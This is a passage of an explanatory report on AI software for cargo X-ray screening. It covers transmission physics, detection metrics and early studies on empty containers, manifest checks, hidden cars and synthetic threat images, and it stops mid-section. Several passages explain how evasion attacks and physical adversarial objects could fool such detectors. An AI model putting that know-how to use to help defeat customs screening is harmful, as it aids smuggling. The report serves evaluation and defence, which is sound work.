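# Adversarial concealment and the robustness of automated X-ray screening of cargo

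## How cargo X-ray screening works and what it means to fool it

Customs services use X-ray machines to look inside shipping containers, lorries and cars without opening them, a practice known as non-intrusive inspection. For most of its history, an officer has studied each grey image on a screen and decided whether somebody should open the doors. In the mid-2000s, researchers began to publish work on software that could read these images. Customs agencies now want to buy such software, largely because they have too many images for their staff to handle. The scanners of U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) produce tens of thousands of images a day, according to Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026), and in April 2026 the agency asked companies for software to help its officers keep up.

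Unlike most image-recognition software, cargo-screening software has to work against people who are trying to fool it. Someone who hides cigarettes in a container stands to make money if the inspector or software reading the X-ray image misses them. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field's first decade, lists the usual motives for concealment: avoiding duties on legal goods, trading in prohibited or counterfeit ones, laundering money, and evading sanctions. How well the software resists deception depends a good deal on what the scanner measures and where in the inspection the software is used.

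### From shipping documents to physical search

The inspection of a container travelling by lorry to a land crossing into the United States starts before it arrives, when CBP already has its electronic shipping information. *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino, 2026), testimony to Congress by the official then in charge of the agency's ports of entry, describes how CBP combines that information with law enforcement intelligence and a computer system for risk targeting to select shipments for closer inspection. Customs services often add a small random sample, which Rogers and colleagues explain is meant to catch criminals who have learned to make a shipment appear low-risk on paper.

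*Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two arrangements for scanning lorries at border crossings. In the older one, the driver stops at a booth, where an officer checks documents and asks questions. The lorry goes through the large scanner only if that officer refers it to what US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) calls secondary inspection. Since 2020, CBP has also been putting drive-through scanners ahead of the booth. An officer in a command centre reviews the image and sends a decision to the booth officer, who does the normal checks whatever the image showed and can refer the lorry because of either the image or the checks.

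When an image shows an anomaly, officers next have to find its exact location in the vehicle or cargo. In secondary inspection, they may use dogs or handheld instruments that examine one part of a vehicle at a time. If they still suspect something, they search by hand, which can mean unloading the cargo, removing panels or drilling. Officers want to limit these hand searches, which Rogers and colleagues call very slow and expensive because they must be documented well enough for a court and carefully enough that the owner of an innocent load has no claim for compensation.

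Software can be used at more than one point in this sequence, and the consequences of a mistake depend on where it is used. Rogers and colleagues distinguish "assisted inspection", where the software marks regions of an image that an officer will study anyway, from "assisted selection", where the software's reading helps decide which containers get attention at all. Assisted selection only makes sense if scanners are fast enough to image nearly everything. CBP's plans include elements of both. The *Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work* (2023), in which CBP's parent department, DHS, told contractors what to build, describes the desired end state as a platform that analyses low-risk traffic autonomously and helps officers with the high-risk and complicated images. The 2026 request, as Washington Technology reports it, emphasises keeping a human in the loop.

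If an officer looks at every image, the officer may still catch a hidden item that the software misses. If the software clears low-risk images by itself, an item it misses will get through unless the booth officer or a random check happens to catch the lorry for some other reason. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable when an officer reviews every image but alarming when the software clears some alone.

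### What the picture records

A transmission image is a map of how much of an X-ray beam got through. The source stands on one side of the load and a bank of sensors on the other. As the beam crosses the load, atoms in its path remove some of the photons, and each sensor counts what is left. (Some machines instead collect X-rays that bounce back towards the source, a method known as backscatter. According to GAO, many systems produce both kinds of picture, because the two have different strengths and vehicles carry all sorts of things.)

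The attenuation law says how much gets through. In the form that the trade magazine Spectroscopy gives, with the more common symbol μ for the coefficient, it reads

I = I₀ · e^(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity of the beam before it meets the material, I the intensity afterwards, x the thickness of the material, and μ a number that expresses how strongly the material absorbs or scatters X-rays. The decay is exponential because each further slice of material removes the same *fraction* of whatever reaches it. Two slices that each halve the beam leave a quarter of it.

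The coefficient μ depends on the chemical element, the density and the photon energy. *X-Ray and Gamma-Ray Data*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tabulates attenuation coefficients for 92 elements and 48 compounds and mixtures, over photon energies that span several orders of magnitude. Physicists therefore know very well how individual materials attenuate X-rays. But each pixel records only the fraction I/I₀, which can be the same for a thin piece of a strongly absorbing material and a thick piece of a weakly absorbing one.

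Overlap adds to this. Suppose one object passes 50% of the beam and another, somewhere behind it, passes 80%. The second object receives only the half that the first let through, and passes 80% of that half:

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Together, the two objects let through 40% of the X-rays. Swapping them doesn't change the result, because the fractions they let through are multiplied, so the image doesn't show which object is in front.

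Logarithms make this easier because they turn products into sums. The negative natural logarithm of 0.5 is about 0.69 and that of 0.8 is about 0.22. Their sum is about 0.92, the negative logarithm of 0.4. On this scale every object along the path contributes its own amount, μ times x, and the pixel records the total. A single pixel's total can't be separated into its parts, because 0.92 might come from the two objects above, one object that passes 40%, or five objects that each absorb less. Human readers and software therefore also use the neighbouring pixels, looking for edges, outlines and repeated shapes that show where one object stops and another begins.

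In an ordinary photograph, the nearest opaque object hides whatever is behind it, so a newspaper held in front of a face blocks the face from view. A transmission image would show both, overlapping. Rogers and colleagues list this translucency among the differences between cargo images and natural ones, along with clutter, noise and the skewed perspective of a beam that fans out from its source.

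Researchers can also use the multiplication rule to simulate scans. Multiplying the transmission image of a real item on its own by a scan of a harmless load, pixel by pixel, approximates a scan of that load with the item inside. Developers rely on this technique, called threat image projection, because real images of smuggled goods are scarce. Division reverses the process, so dividing the 40% above by the 80% of the second object gives the 50% of the first. The simulated scan is only approximate because the rule ignores photons that scatter into neighbouring sensors and random fluctuations in the photon count at each sensor. It also assumes a single X-ray energy, while the sources in cargo scanners emit a broad range.

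### What a second beam energy adds

That dependence on energy can be turned to advantage. Scan the load twice with beams of different energy and each pixel has two readings. For a single material of thickness x, the logarithm of the first reading is −μ₁x and that of the second is −μ₂x, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the material's coefficients at the two energies. Divide one by the other and the thickness cancels:

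log T₁ / log T₂ = μ₁ / μ₂

with T₁ and T₂ standing for the fractions that got through. What remains is a property of the material alone. One scan can't separate "thin and absorbent" from "thick and not", and in principle two scans can.

In practice, a second energy helps modestly. Each beam contains a spread of energies, so the ratio varies with thickness, and engineers have to calibrate the machine by measuring known samples and building a lookup table. Noise also blurs the result. Rogers and colleagues found that researchers had mostly given up on identifying individual elements from commercial cargo scans and instead sorted materials into broad groups, such as organic material, light metals and heavy metals. They also found that classifying pixels one at a time gave poor results, and that methods improved when they pooled the evidence over whole regions. Where two materials overlap, the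 ratio describes the mixture, so a second energy narrows the possible explanations for a pixel but doesn't reduce them to one.

### Three jobs for the software

The phrase "AI that reads the scans" covers tasks so different that success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

The most familiar task is finding a known kind of item. Developers collect many images that contain the item, mark where it is, and train a model to mark it in new images. The model usually outputs a box around the suspected item, with a confidence score. Computer vision researchers call this software a detector, and nearly all the research on adversarial attacks in X-ray screening concerns such detectors. (Physicists also use "detector" for the hardware that measures X-rays, which this report calls the sensor.) A detector has no category for a kind of item that was absent from its training images.

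The second task is to spot anything unusual. The model learns what normal loads or normal vehicles look like and marks whatever differs, so nobody needs a library of contraband images. The drawback is that most unusual things are innocent. Rogers and colleagues discuss a proposal to compare a new scan of a vehicle with an older scan of the same vehicle, window by window, and flag the parts that no longer match. They object that a changed region will very rarely be an actual threat, and expect the false alarm rate to be extremely high. This is a fair objection to the whole approach, because the software can detect that part of an image is unusual but can't identify the cause.

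The remaining task is to compare the load with its declaration. Every commercial shipment travels with a manifest, which assigns the goods to categories in an international coding system. Software can check whether the image looks like the declared category or, in the simplest case, whether a container declared empty is empty. Because this check uses evidence from outside the image, it can catch a load that looks ordinary but doesn't match its declaration. It is of little use when two categories of goods look alike under X-rays.

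CBP wants all of these. In the 2023 statement of work, DHS asks for algorithms that detect anomalies, detect specific categories of items and verify cargo against the tariff schedule, in both uniform and mixed loads. It also asks for detection of modifications to the vehicle, which is perhaps best thought of as anomaly detection applied to the lorry instead of its cargo. DHS acknowledges in the same document that one algorithm may not do all of this and that CBP may need an ensemble.

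### Clutter, concealment and attack

"Fooling" the software can also mean several things, and it helps to sort them by what the person who packed the load intended.

The lowest level is accidental clutter, where nobody is trying to hide anything. Containers are full of goods that overlap in the image, and their shapes may obscure an item of interest. A detector that can't cope with this is of no use at a port, whether or not anyone is smuggling, and a test on images from everyday trade mainly measures how well a detector handles accidental clutter.

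The next level is ordinary concealment, in which someone hides an item among or behind other goods so that an inspector won't notice it, without trying to fool any particular software. Sabatino describes a case from November 2025 in which officers at a bridge in Laredo, Texas, intercepted nearly 2,000 pounds of methamphetamine in a lorry hauling decorative items. Sabatino also told Congress that smuggling organisations have large resources and can adjust their concealment tactics. Such adjustments make trouble for screening software because a model learns from past images, and when smugglers change how they pack, new images differ from the ones it learned on. Machine-learning researchers call this difference a distribution shift. It can also happen innocently, for instance when a port installs a new make of scanner.

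In an adversarial attack, someone computes a change to the input that is meant to make a particular kind of model err. In a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) calls a change to the input of a model already in use an "evasion attack". It calls the result an "adversarial example", an input that resembles the original but produces the answer the attacker wants.

A simple example shows why such inputs exist. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results, and every weight is either 0.05 or -0.05. An attacker then shifts each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift is too small for a person to notice, but together they lower the score by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. Random noise of the same size would have much less effect because most of it would cancel out. Real detectors are far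 more complicated, but they respond to small changes roughly as a weighted sum does, and the mathematics developers use to train them can also be used to find which way to shift each pixel.

Good concealment removes or buries information in the X-ray image, so it works against both the officer and the software. An adversarial attack exploits patterns that a trained model has learned, and may leave the item plainly visible to a person. A detector's success against either method is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against the other. DHS asks contractors for a system that can "adapt to adversarial adaptations", a phrase that covers both methods, but a contractor could satisfy it with evidence about only one.

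### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

Researchers classify adversarial attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, architecture and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST also describes grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained values. White-box attacks assume an implausibly well-informed attacker, and NIST explains that they serve mainly to test a system against the worst case. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind.

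That last judgement may not apply at a border, because it assumes a model on a cloud service that anyone can query as often as they like. A customs agency's detector doesn't take queries from the public, and every trial would require a real shipment with a real chance of seizure. The more relevant black-box case is probably transfer, where the attacker computes a change against some other model and hopes that it also works on the unseen one. Experiments can measure how often it does.

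Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. A digital attack changes the pixel values in the image file. To do that to a customs scan, someone would have to get between the scanner and the software, which is a computer break-in that the agency presumably has the usual protections against. A smuggler controls the load, so the realistic attack is a physical one. The smuggler makes a real object and places it in the cargo, and the agency's own scanner produces the image.

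Adversarial changes that work on a digital image often fail once they are manufactured and imaged again. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred studies, most of them about cameras, describes these two steps. First the attacker has to manufacture the computed pattern, and a low-resolution printer or the wrong paper spoils the detail. Then a camera has to capture the object under whatever light, angle, distance and weather there is at the time. The survey writes the result as x + R(M(δ), c), where x is the original scene, δ the computed change, M the manufacturing step, R the re-imaging step and c the conditions at the time. Physical attacks on cameras tend to use bold printed patches, hats and T-shirts instead of faint noise because bold patterns survive both steps.

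Those patches would have little effect on an X-ray scanner. Ink changes the light that a surface reflects into a camera, but a transmission image combines the effects of everything along the beam's path. A film of ink adds almost nothing to that total, and its colour does not register. In the earlier example, two objects together pass 40% of the beam. Adding a printed layer that passes 99.9% would change the pixel from 0.4 to 0.3996, a difference so small that random fluctuation in the photon count would usually hide it.

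Physics also limits the attacker, because an object added to an X-ray scene can only darken the image, ignoring scatter. It multiplies the detector's reading by a number below one, whereas a pattern shown to a camera can make a spot either brighter or darker. To mislead an X-ray detector physically, an attacker therefore has to use the shape and material of solid objects, which is harder than fooling a camera but still possible. The X-Adv experiment tried this approach on baggage detectors.

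### Keeping score

Most cargo studies report a detection rate, the share of target-containing images that the software flags, and a false alarm rate, the share of target-free images that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a program that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%. The software gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold that its operators choose. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

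Because contraband is rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 lorries in 10,000 carry something illegal, and that a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent lorries. An officer who acts on a flag will therefore find something about one time in twelve. The share of flags that are right is called precision. Accuracy, the share of all images that the software gets right, is close to useless here, since a program that never flags anything would score 99.9%. DHS requires vendors to report four counts for every model (right flags, wrong flags, right clearances and wrong clearances), which are enough to calculate all of these measures.

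Studies of detectors that draw boxes usually report mean average precision (mAP), and most research on attacks uses it. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a set limit, often one half. For each kind of item, researchers rank the detector's boxes by confidence and go down the list, recording the precision so far each time a box correctly finds a new target. The average precision is the average of those values over all the targets that exist, with a zero for each one the detector never found. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all kinds of item, on a scale from 0 to 100.

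A case with two targets shows how it behaves. Say the detector draws three boxes and, in order of confidence, they are right, wrong and right. The precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so the score is about 83. If the wrong box had come out on top, the two values would be 1/2 and 2/3, and the score about 58, even though the detector still found both targets. And if it had put the right box first but missed the second target altogether, the score would be 50. (Some benchmarks smooth these values before they average them, which shifts the results a little.)

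mAP falls both when a detector misses items and when it confidently reports items that aren't there, and you can't tell from the score alone which happened. If an attack cuts a detector's mAP from 80 to 40, the share of items that now get through could be more or less than half. mAP also scores individual boxes, whereas a customs officer decides whether to open a whole lorry. One box in roughly the right place may be enough for the officer to open it, even if the box fails the overlap rule.

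## Early cargo tests: empty containers, declared contents and hidden cars

In the early cargo experiments, researchers asked one question about the whole image of a container: is it empty, does the load match the paperwork, or is there a car inside? They mostly didn't use bounding boxes or mAP. The best-documented tests date from 2013 to 2016, and many came from one group at University College London (UCL). The tests are dated because image recognition has changed a great deal, but the researchers described how they tested, which customs services and scanner makers seldom do. Rogers and colleagues note that industry kept most cargo work in-house for commercial and security reasons.

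### Is the empty container empty?

About a fifth of containers are declared empty, and customs services have several reasons to check them. A shipper may lie on the declaration. Criminals may intercept a container, hide contraband in it and recover the contraband further along the route. A container that is heavier than declared is also a safety hazard when stacked at a port. If software could confirm which containers are empty, they could go through a separate automated lane.

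Checking that a container is empty is the easiest case for the software, because there is no cargo to hide an object. It still isn't trivial, because parts of the container can look like small loads up close, container types differ, and many containers are damaged or have rubbish on the floor. One early program used hand-written rules to find the floor, walls and roof, then looked for objects between them. Its developers reported 97.2% accuracy.

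Rogers and colleagues built a system that learned from examples instead. It cut each image into squares of 96 by 96 pixels and described each square by its brightness statistics, counts of simple patterns such as edges and blobs, and its position in the image. Position helps because a vertical bar is normal in some parts of a container and odd in others. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then scored each square for signs of a load. If the highest score in the image passed a threshold, the system classified the container as loaded. For training, the researchers used threat image projection to insert objects into scans of empty containers, which gave them harder examples than everyday traffic does.

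On real traffic, the system flagged 99.3% of loaded containers and 0.7% of empty ones. The researchers also tested it on synthetic images of small loads in otherwise empty containers. It detected 90% of loads equivalent to a litre of water while falsely flagging 1 in 197 empty containers. At the same detection rate for a synthetic drug load, it falsely flagged 1 in 605.

The 99.3% is weak evidence about smuggling, because an ordinary loaded container usually holds plenty of goods that nobody is hiding. The 90% is more relevant. Suppose 2,000 containers arrive declared empty and five of them have a small load hidden inside. At the rates for the litre of water, the software would flag four or five of those and about ten that really are empty. Roughly one search in three would find something, which customs officers would probably welcome. But the test objects came from the same kind of synthesis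 as the training images, and a model can learn to detect traces of the insertion rather than the object. Rogers (2018), in *Automated analysis of X-ray images for cargo security*, later proposed a way to check for this.

### The same task as anomaly detection

Andrews, Morton and Griffin (2016), in *Detecting Anomalous Data Using Auto-Encoders*, tested anomaly detection using empty containers, with only one class of image in training. They shrank every image to 32 by 9 pixels and trained an auto-encoder, a network that encodes an image as a set of features and tries to rebuild it from them. A network trained only on empty containers should rebuild another empty container well and a loaded one badly, so a large residual, the difference between the original and rebuilt images, is a sign of something unusual. A second program drew a boundary around the normal examples and treated anything outside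 it as an anomaly.

Rogers and colleagues report that the best version was 99.2% accurate when empty containers were the normal class. When they reversed the test, treating loaded containers as normal and empty ones as the anomaly, the best accuracy fell to 92.99%, which is nearly nine times as many errors. Empty containers look much alike, so the boundary around them can be tight. Loaded containers can hold almost anything, so a boundary wide enough to include them all will also include some anomalies.

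Most cargo screening is like the harder version but even more difficult, because the anomaly is rarely as obvious as a missing load. An image of 288 pixels can show whether a container is full, but it has lost most of the detail an officer would search for contraband.

Andrews (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for Security Imaging*, makes the case for anomaly detection by arguing that looking for particular threats fails once smugglers have refined how they conceal them, and that customs officers often find such goods because something about a load seems odd. The system in that paper divided full-size images into small patches and scored them with isolation trees. Each tree splits the patches into two groups at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, then splits those groups in the same way until the patches are separated. An odd patch tends to end up alone after a few splits, whereas a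 typical one has many near-copies and takes longer to separate. The output was a heat map for an officer to study. Andrews judged the system only by looking at example outputs, so there is no detection rate to report.

A figure does exist for parcels, which the same group studied later. Griffin, in *Unexpected Item in the Bagging Area*, reported that an anomaly detector found 90% of firearms while raising false alarms on 18% of ordinary parcels.

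### Does the load match its declaration?

Software can still check a loaded container against its manifest, which lists the goods by Harmonized System (HS) code. Customs services have large archives of scans labelled with these codes, from which software can learn what each kind of goods usually looks like.

Tuszynski and colleagues tried this in 2013 with 92 categories and a very simple description of the image. They took a histogram, meaning a count of how many pixels fall in each band of brightness, on the logarithmic scale. For each category they worked out the typical histogram of its training images. They then measured how far a new image lay from it by adding up the differences:

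d = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − mᵢ|

where hᵢ is the new image's count in band i, mᵢ the median count for the category, and wᵢ a weight that reflects how much that band varies within the category. A small d means that the image looks like the declared goods. The histogram records how much of the image is dark but nothing about where the dark parts are, so a neat stack and a jumble of the same goods could produce the same numbers.

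Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Joint Shape and Texture Based X-Ray Cargo Image Classification*, used more of the information in each image. They described each image by shape and texture, hoping to capture both how the goods were stacked and what they looked like inside. Their software matched small pieces of the image to a learned set of visual patterns, then used the mix of patterns to assign the image to one of 22 categories.

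Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2016) report the results of both experiments in *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning*. Zhang's method ranked the right category first for 51% of images and in its top three for 78%. Tuszynski's ranked it first for 31% and in its top five for 65%. Rogers and colleagues call Zhang's work a slight improvement, but the tests are hardly comparable because Zhang's had 22 categories and Tuszynski's had 92. If the categories were equally common, a blind guess would be right 4.5% of the time in Zhang's test and 1.1% in Tuszynski's, so Tuszynski's cruder method did better relative to guessing.

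Neither result is good enough for an agency to act on the software's first choice. But customs officers only need to know whether the goods the shipper declared are plausible, which is an easier question than identifying the goods from scratch. Tuszynski and colleagues' method verified the declared category with 48% accuracy at a false alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applies to honest shipments, it would produce 500 unnecessary alarms in every 10,000, far too many to follow up by hand.

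Rogers and colleagues also object that Zhang and colleagues excluded a group of loads as untypical. A working system has to read those loads too, and a smuggler could deliberately pack that way. A test that excludes them can fairly measure everyday sorting and still be misleading about concealment.

Later work combined the image with other evidence. Che, Xing and Zhang (2018), in *A Comprehensive Solution for Deep-Learning Based Cargo Inspection*, trained a neural network to tell similar goods apart, used cargo manifest data to rule out implausible answers, and had a person judge the resulting codes. They also arranged the codes in a tree, so that the system could give a broader answer when it was more likely to be right than a specific one. That seems sensible for customs work, because an officer who learns that a load declared as fruit looks like machinery doesn't need to know which machine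 it is.

By then at least one customs service was developing software for daily use. China Customs' *Automating image analysis* (2024) describes a project that began in 2017 and whose software now runs on hundreds of scanners, including large ones for containers and lorries. The software recognises more than 2,000 types of goods. It uses the declaration to select which recognition programs to run, so a shipment declared as milk powder doesn't go through the program for meat. The agency accepted only programs with a recognition accuracy above 95% for the first nationwide versions.

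In use, goods under the same HS code could look very different, and a program might recognise some of them much better than others. Running several programs on one image also raised the false alarm rate. If 20 programs each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless images, and their errors are independent, about 18% of harmless images will set off at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). The agency let each regional office drop the programs it didn't need, and reports that this increased accuracy on large scanners by about 5% and cut their false alarm rate by about 8%.

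China Customs also credits the system's alarms with more than 20,000 detected smuggling attempts since 2022. These figures are the agency's own, and it doesn't say how many alarms the system raised to produce those finds, estimate what the software missed, or describe the images used to measure accuracy. The article is good evidence that declaration checking has become part of routine inspection in China, but it doesn't give enough information to compare the software with the experiments of 2013 and 2014, or to judge how well it works against a shipper who expects it.

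### A detector for hidden cars

The UCL group's detector looked for one known kind of item, cars. Criminals ship cars in containers to evade tax, commit export fraud and move stolen vehicles, and a car is large enough to have a recognisable outline on a cargo scan. In a small test, the first version, from 2014, found every car with a false alarm rate of 1.23%. For the second version, Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues used more images and included cars that other goods partly or completely covered (*Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using deep learning*, 2016).

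All the images came from one rail scanner. Several months of traffic yielded 79 images with at least one car, showing 192 cars in all. Some cars stood alone in a container, some were stacked, and some had goods in front of or behind them. The researchers also drew three separate sets of 10,000 images without cars for training, tuning and the final test.

The detector worked window by window. It slid a square of 512 by 512 pixels across the scan in steps of 64 pixels, which makes about 200 overlapping windows for a long container. Each window got a score for how much it looked like a car, and the highest became the score of the image:

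p(image) = max of p(window 1), p(window 2), …

The software flagged a container if its highest window score reached the threshold. Using the maximum suits the task because a single car matters, however ordinary the rest of the load is. But one wrongly scored window can also trigger a false alarm for a container with no car, so the error rate per window has to be far lower than the error rate per image.

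The researchers had only 192 cars to learn from, so they took many overlapping windows around each one, including windows that showed only part of a car. This gave them about 140 times as many training windows and taught the software to recognise off-centre cars. To test the software on cars it hadn't seen, they trained it on 78 of the car images, scored the one left out, and repeated this for every image.

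They compared several ways of describing a window. For each, they set the highest threshold that still caught all 79 car images, then counted false alarms among 10,000 test images without cars.

| What the software used to describe a window | False alarms per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Brightness histograms | 520 |
| A learned vocabulary of visual patterns | 105 |
| Network trained on cargo scans, 11 layers | 47 |
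| Fixed patterns such as edges, lines and blobs | 35 |
| Network trained on ordinary photographs | 34 |
| Network trained on cargo scans, 18 layers | 22 |

The best result, 22 false alarms in 10,000, is the rate the paper reports as one in 454. Most of these false alarms were understandable because the images showed vans, motorbikes or other vehicles. Without them, the rate falls to 8 in 10,000. More surprisingly, a network trained only on ordinary photographs came close to the best result, with only a simple classifier on top trained on X-rays. Much of what identifies a car therefore seems to carry over from photographs to X-rays.

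### Cars behind other goods

Jaccard and colleagues describe the images with covered cars as "challenging adversarial examples", but nobody had computed a change to mislead the model. The images show ordinary concealment, or clutter if the shipper was only filling the space. The experiment therefore does not show how the model would respond to an adversarial attack.

Besides using real images, the researchers ran a controlled test five times. Each time, they took a scan of a car and added randomly chosen objects at random places, scoring the image after each addition, until the car was completely covered. The software still found the car in scenes that looked very busy to the eye, and became unreliable only under heavier cover. The amount of cover alone didn't determine the result, because images with the same amount sometimes got different answers.

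The researchers think the logarithm helped, and the arithmetic makes that plausible. At the edge of a car, one pixel might record 50% of the beam and its neighbour, just outside the car, all of it. If goods that pass 20% of the beam cover both, the pixels become 0.1 and 0.2, and the step between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. On the logarithmic scale, the step is about 0.69 with or without the goods, because they add the same amount to both pixels. The car's outline therefore keeps its full contrast on that scale, and a network that has learned the outline can still use it.

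That can't go on for ever, since less of the beam gets through and noise grows relative to the signal. Inserting objects by multiplication leaves out some of that noise, so detection might fail earlier in a real test. The goods were also random. Jaccard and colleagues argue that smugglers would find it difficult to arrange enough cover to defeat the detector, but this is their judgement, and they didn't ask anyone to try.

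### What 79 images can support

The paper's abstract reports a 100% detection rate with one false alarm in 454, but the evidence for the two figures isn't equally strong. The false alarm rate comes from 10,000 images not used in training. The 22 false alarms among them put the true rate for that threshold and scanner between about 0.14% and 0.33%.

The researchers chose the threshold to produce the 100% detection rate, setting it at the lowest score among the 79 images with cars. If the same scanner recorded an 80th image with a car, of the same general kind, each of the 80 would be equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new image would have a 1 in 80 chance of falling below the threshold. A fair estimate of the miss rate is therefore a little over 1%.

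The true miss rate could easily be higher. A detector that misses one car image in 100 has about a 45% chance of detecting all 79, since 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.45, and one that misses 1 in 25 still has about a 4% chance. Jaccard and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty by adding one invented failure to their results, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 100% for the detection rate.

Only the covered cars test concealment, so the claim that matters most for smuggling rests on the smallest part of the data. The paper doesn't give the number of covered cars. If there were 20, a detector that missed one covered car in seven would still have nearly a 5% chance of finding all of them.

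These calculations also treat the images as independent. Containers on the same train may come from one exporter who packs them all alike, so an image left out of training is an easy test if a nearly identical one stays in. The winning method's score also reflects some luck, because the researchers compared the methods on the same 79 images that supplied the final score. Each row of the table depends heavily on one image, because the car image that was hardest for the method set the threshold.

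Jaccard and colleagues found that performance began to level off once they trained on about 50 car images, so more examples would have improved the detector only slowly. This is a good reason to think 79 images were enough to train it for this kind of traffic. But measuring a low miss rate takes many more images. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 car image in 100, a tester would need about 300 in a row without a miss.

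The study also used only one scanner. Another scanner model may have a different beam energy and a different viewing angle, which changes the apparent shape of a car, and the researchers acknowledge that their software might need adjusting for each machine. In the same year, Rogers and colleagues wrote that they knew of no cargo study that had tested its software on images from a different scanner.

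Even so, Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2017) repeated in the journal version of the paper that this performance made the method "suitable for deployment in the field". (Rapiscan Systems, which made the scanner, helped fund the work and employed one of the authors.) The claim is reasonable if the software is used to draw an officer's attention to a car. It took 2.6 seconds per image, raised few false alarms and produced a heat map that an officer could check at a glance. Somebody would still have to compare the result with the manifest, because shipping a declared car is legal. But 79 images are far too few to justify letting the software clear containers by itself.

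### Cargo images are still hard to get

Published cargo research continued on a modest scale after 2016. *Improving customs' border control by creating a reference database* describes the ACXIS project, which developed automatic target recognition for cargo scans at border crossings. Krebbers's master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *On the application of deep learning methods in the real world*, applied deep learning to container scans and had a supervisor from Dutch customs. The newest study, *From Simulation to Real Scans* (2026), looks for anomalies in maritime cargo using muons instead of X-rays. Muons are particles that reach the ground from cosmic rays.

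Rogers and colleagues thought the field's main problem was the lack of open data. They suggested releasing scans of harmless cargo with anonymised HS codes so researchers could compare methods on the same images. Access is still difficult. According to the 2026 muon study's data statement, samples of the synthetic data are available on request, but the measured scans will not be released.

Researchers who work on bags and parcels have far more data. *OneFocus* (2026) introduced 52,124 captioned images, some synthetic and some real scans from airports, subway stations and parcel facilities. *XSeg* (2026) has 98,644 images for finding contraband in packages and baggage, with the items outlined. Collections of that size are one reason why most later experiments on concealment have used bags.

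## Finding small metal objects: a test built on synthetic images

In another 2016 experiment, the UCL group looked for what it called "small metallic threats", which are much harder to find than cars. A car fills a good part of a container scan, while one of these objects typically covers about 0.1% of the pixels. The objects can lie at any angle, come in many models, and can look like part of an ordinary load. Jaccard and colleagues had no scans of them hidden in real cargo, so they made their own by digitally inserting images of real objects into scans of real containers.

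The paper's networks are long out of date, but cargo researchers still rely on inserted objects. The paper also gives enough detail to work out what such a test measures.

### Why researchers make their own examples

A network needs many images with the target and many without. Harmless images are plentiful, because a scanner on a busy railway line produces them all day. Images with a target are very rare in ordinary traffic, and staging them means packing and scanning a real object in a real load for every new combination. Jaccard and colleagues call that prohibitively costly and slow. Customs services still have the same problem. Indian Customs began building its own image-reading software in 2022, and Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*, write that images of some objects are hard to find, and they recommend synthetic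 ones.

*A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) traces threat image projection to airport baggage screening in the 1990s, where it was used to train and test human screeners. During routine work, the machine inserts a fictional item into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener doesn't react in time, a message appears saying that they missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, 2005). Many airports use such systems because real threats are so rare, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

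For cargo, the UCL group started from scans of single objects. A researcher cropped out the object and traced its outline by hand. Software then divided the pixels in the crop by the average brightness around the object, ignoring any stand or other item in view. The result was the fraction of the beam that the object alone lets through, which the software could multiply into any other scan.

An object that transmits 40% of the beam lowers a pixel from 0.5 to 0.2 over goods that transmit half the beam, but only from 0.1 to 0.04 over goods that transmit a tenth. One scan of an object can therefore produce many images that look quite different.

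The researchers added variety by flipping the objects and slightly changing how strongly they absorbed the beam. The group's method paper, *Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers* (2016), lists further variations, including noise, rotation and magnification. Magnification matters because the beam fans out, so an object looks taller the closer it is to the source. Rogers and colleagues give the scale factor as

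α = 1 + d · (l₁/l₀ − 1)

where d is the object's depth in the container, from 0 on the source side to 1 on the far side, and l₀ and l₁ are its heights in the image at those two extremes. An object that is 60 pixels tall at the near side and 40 at the far side gets a factor of about 0.83 in the middle, which makes it 50 pixels tall.

Turning an object towards or away from the viewer is harder, because an X-ray image is a kind of shadow, and stretching the shadow from one side can't produce the shadow from another. Rogers and colleagues propose either scanning each object from many more angles or computing the image from a three-dimensional design model. Otherwise, the software is given only the poses that somebody has scanned.

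The method paper reports no significant difference, by eye or by measurement, between real threat images and projected ones. This is good evidence that the multiplication works, though a network might still detect traces of the insertion that visual inspection or summary statistics would not reveal.

### From 700 object scans to 100,000 images

The library held about 700 scans of objects of various types, models and poses. The researchers drew 100,000 container images at random from several weeks of rail traffic, about a fifth of which showed empty containers. They inserted an object into half of the images, then used 75% of the collection for training and 25% for testing.

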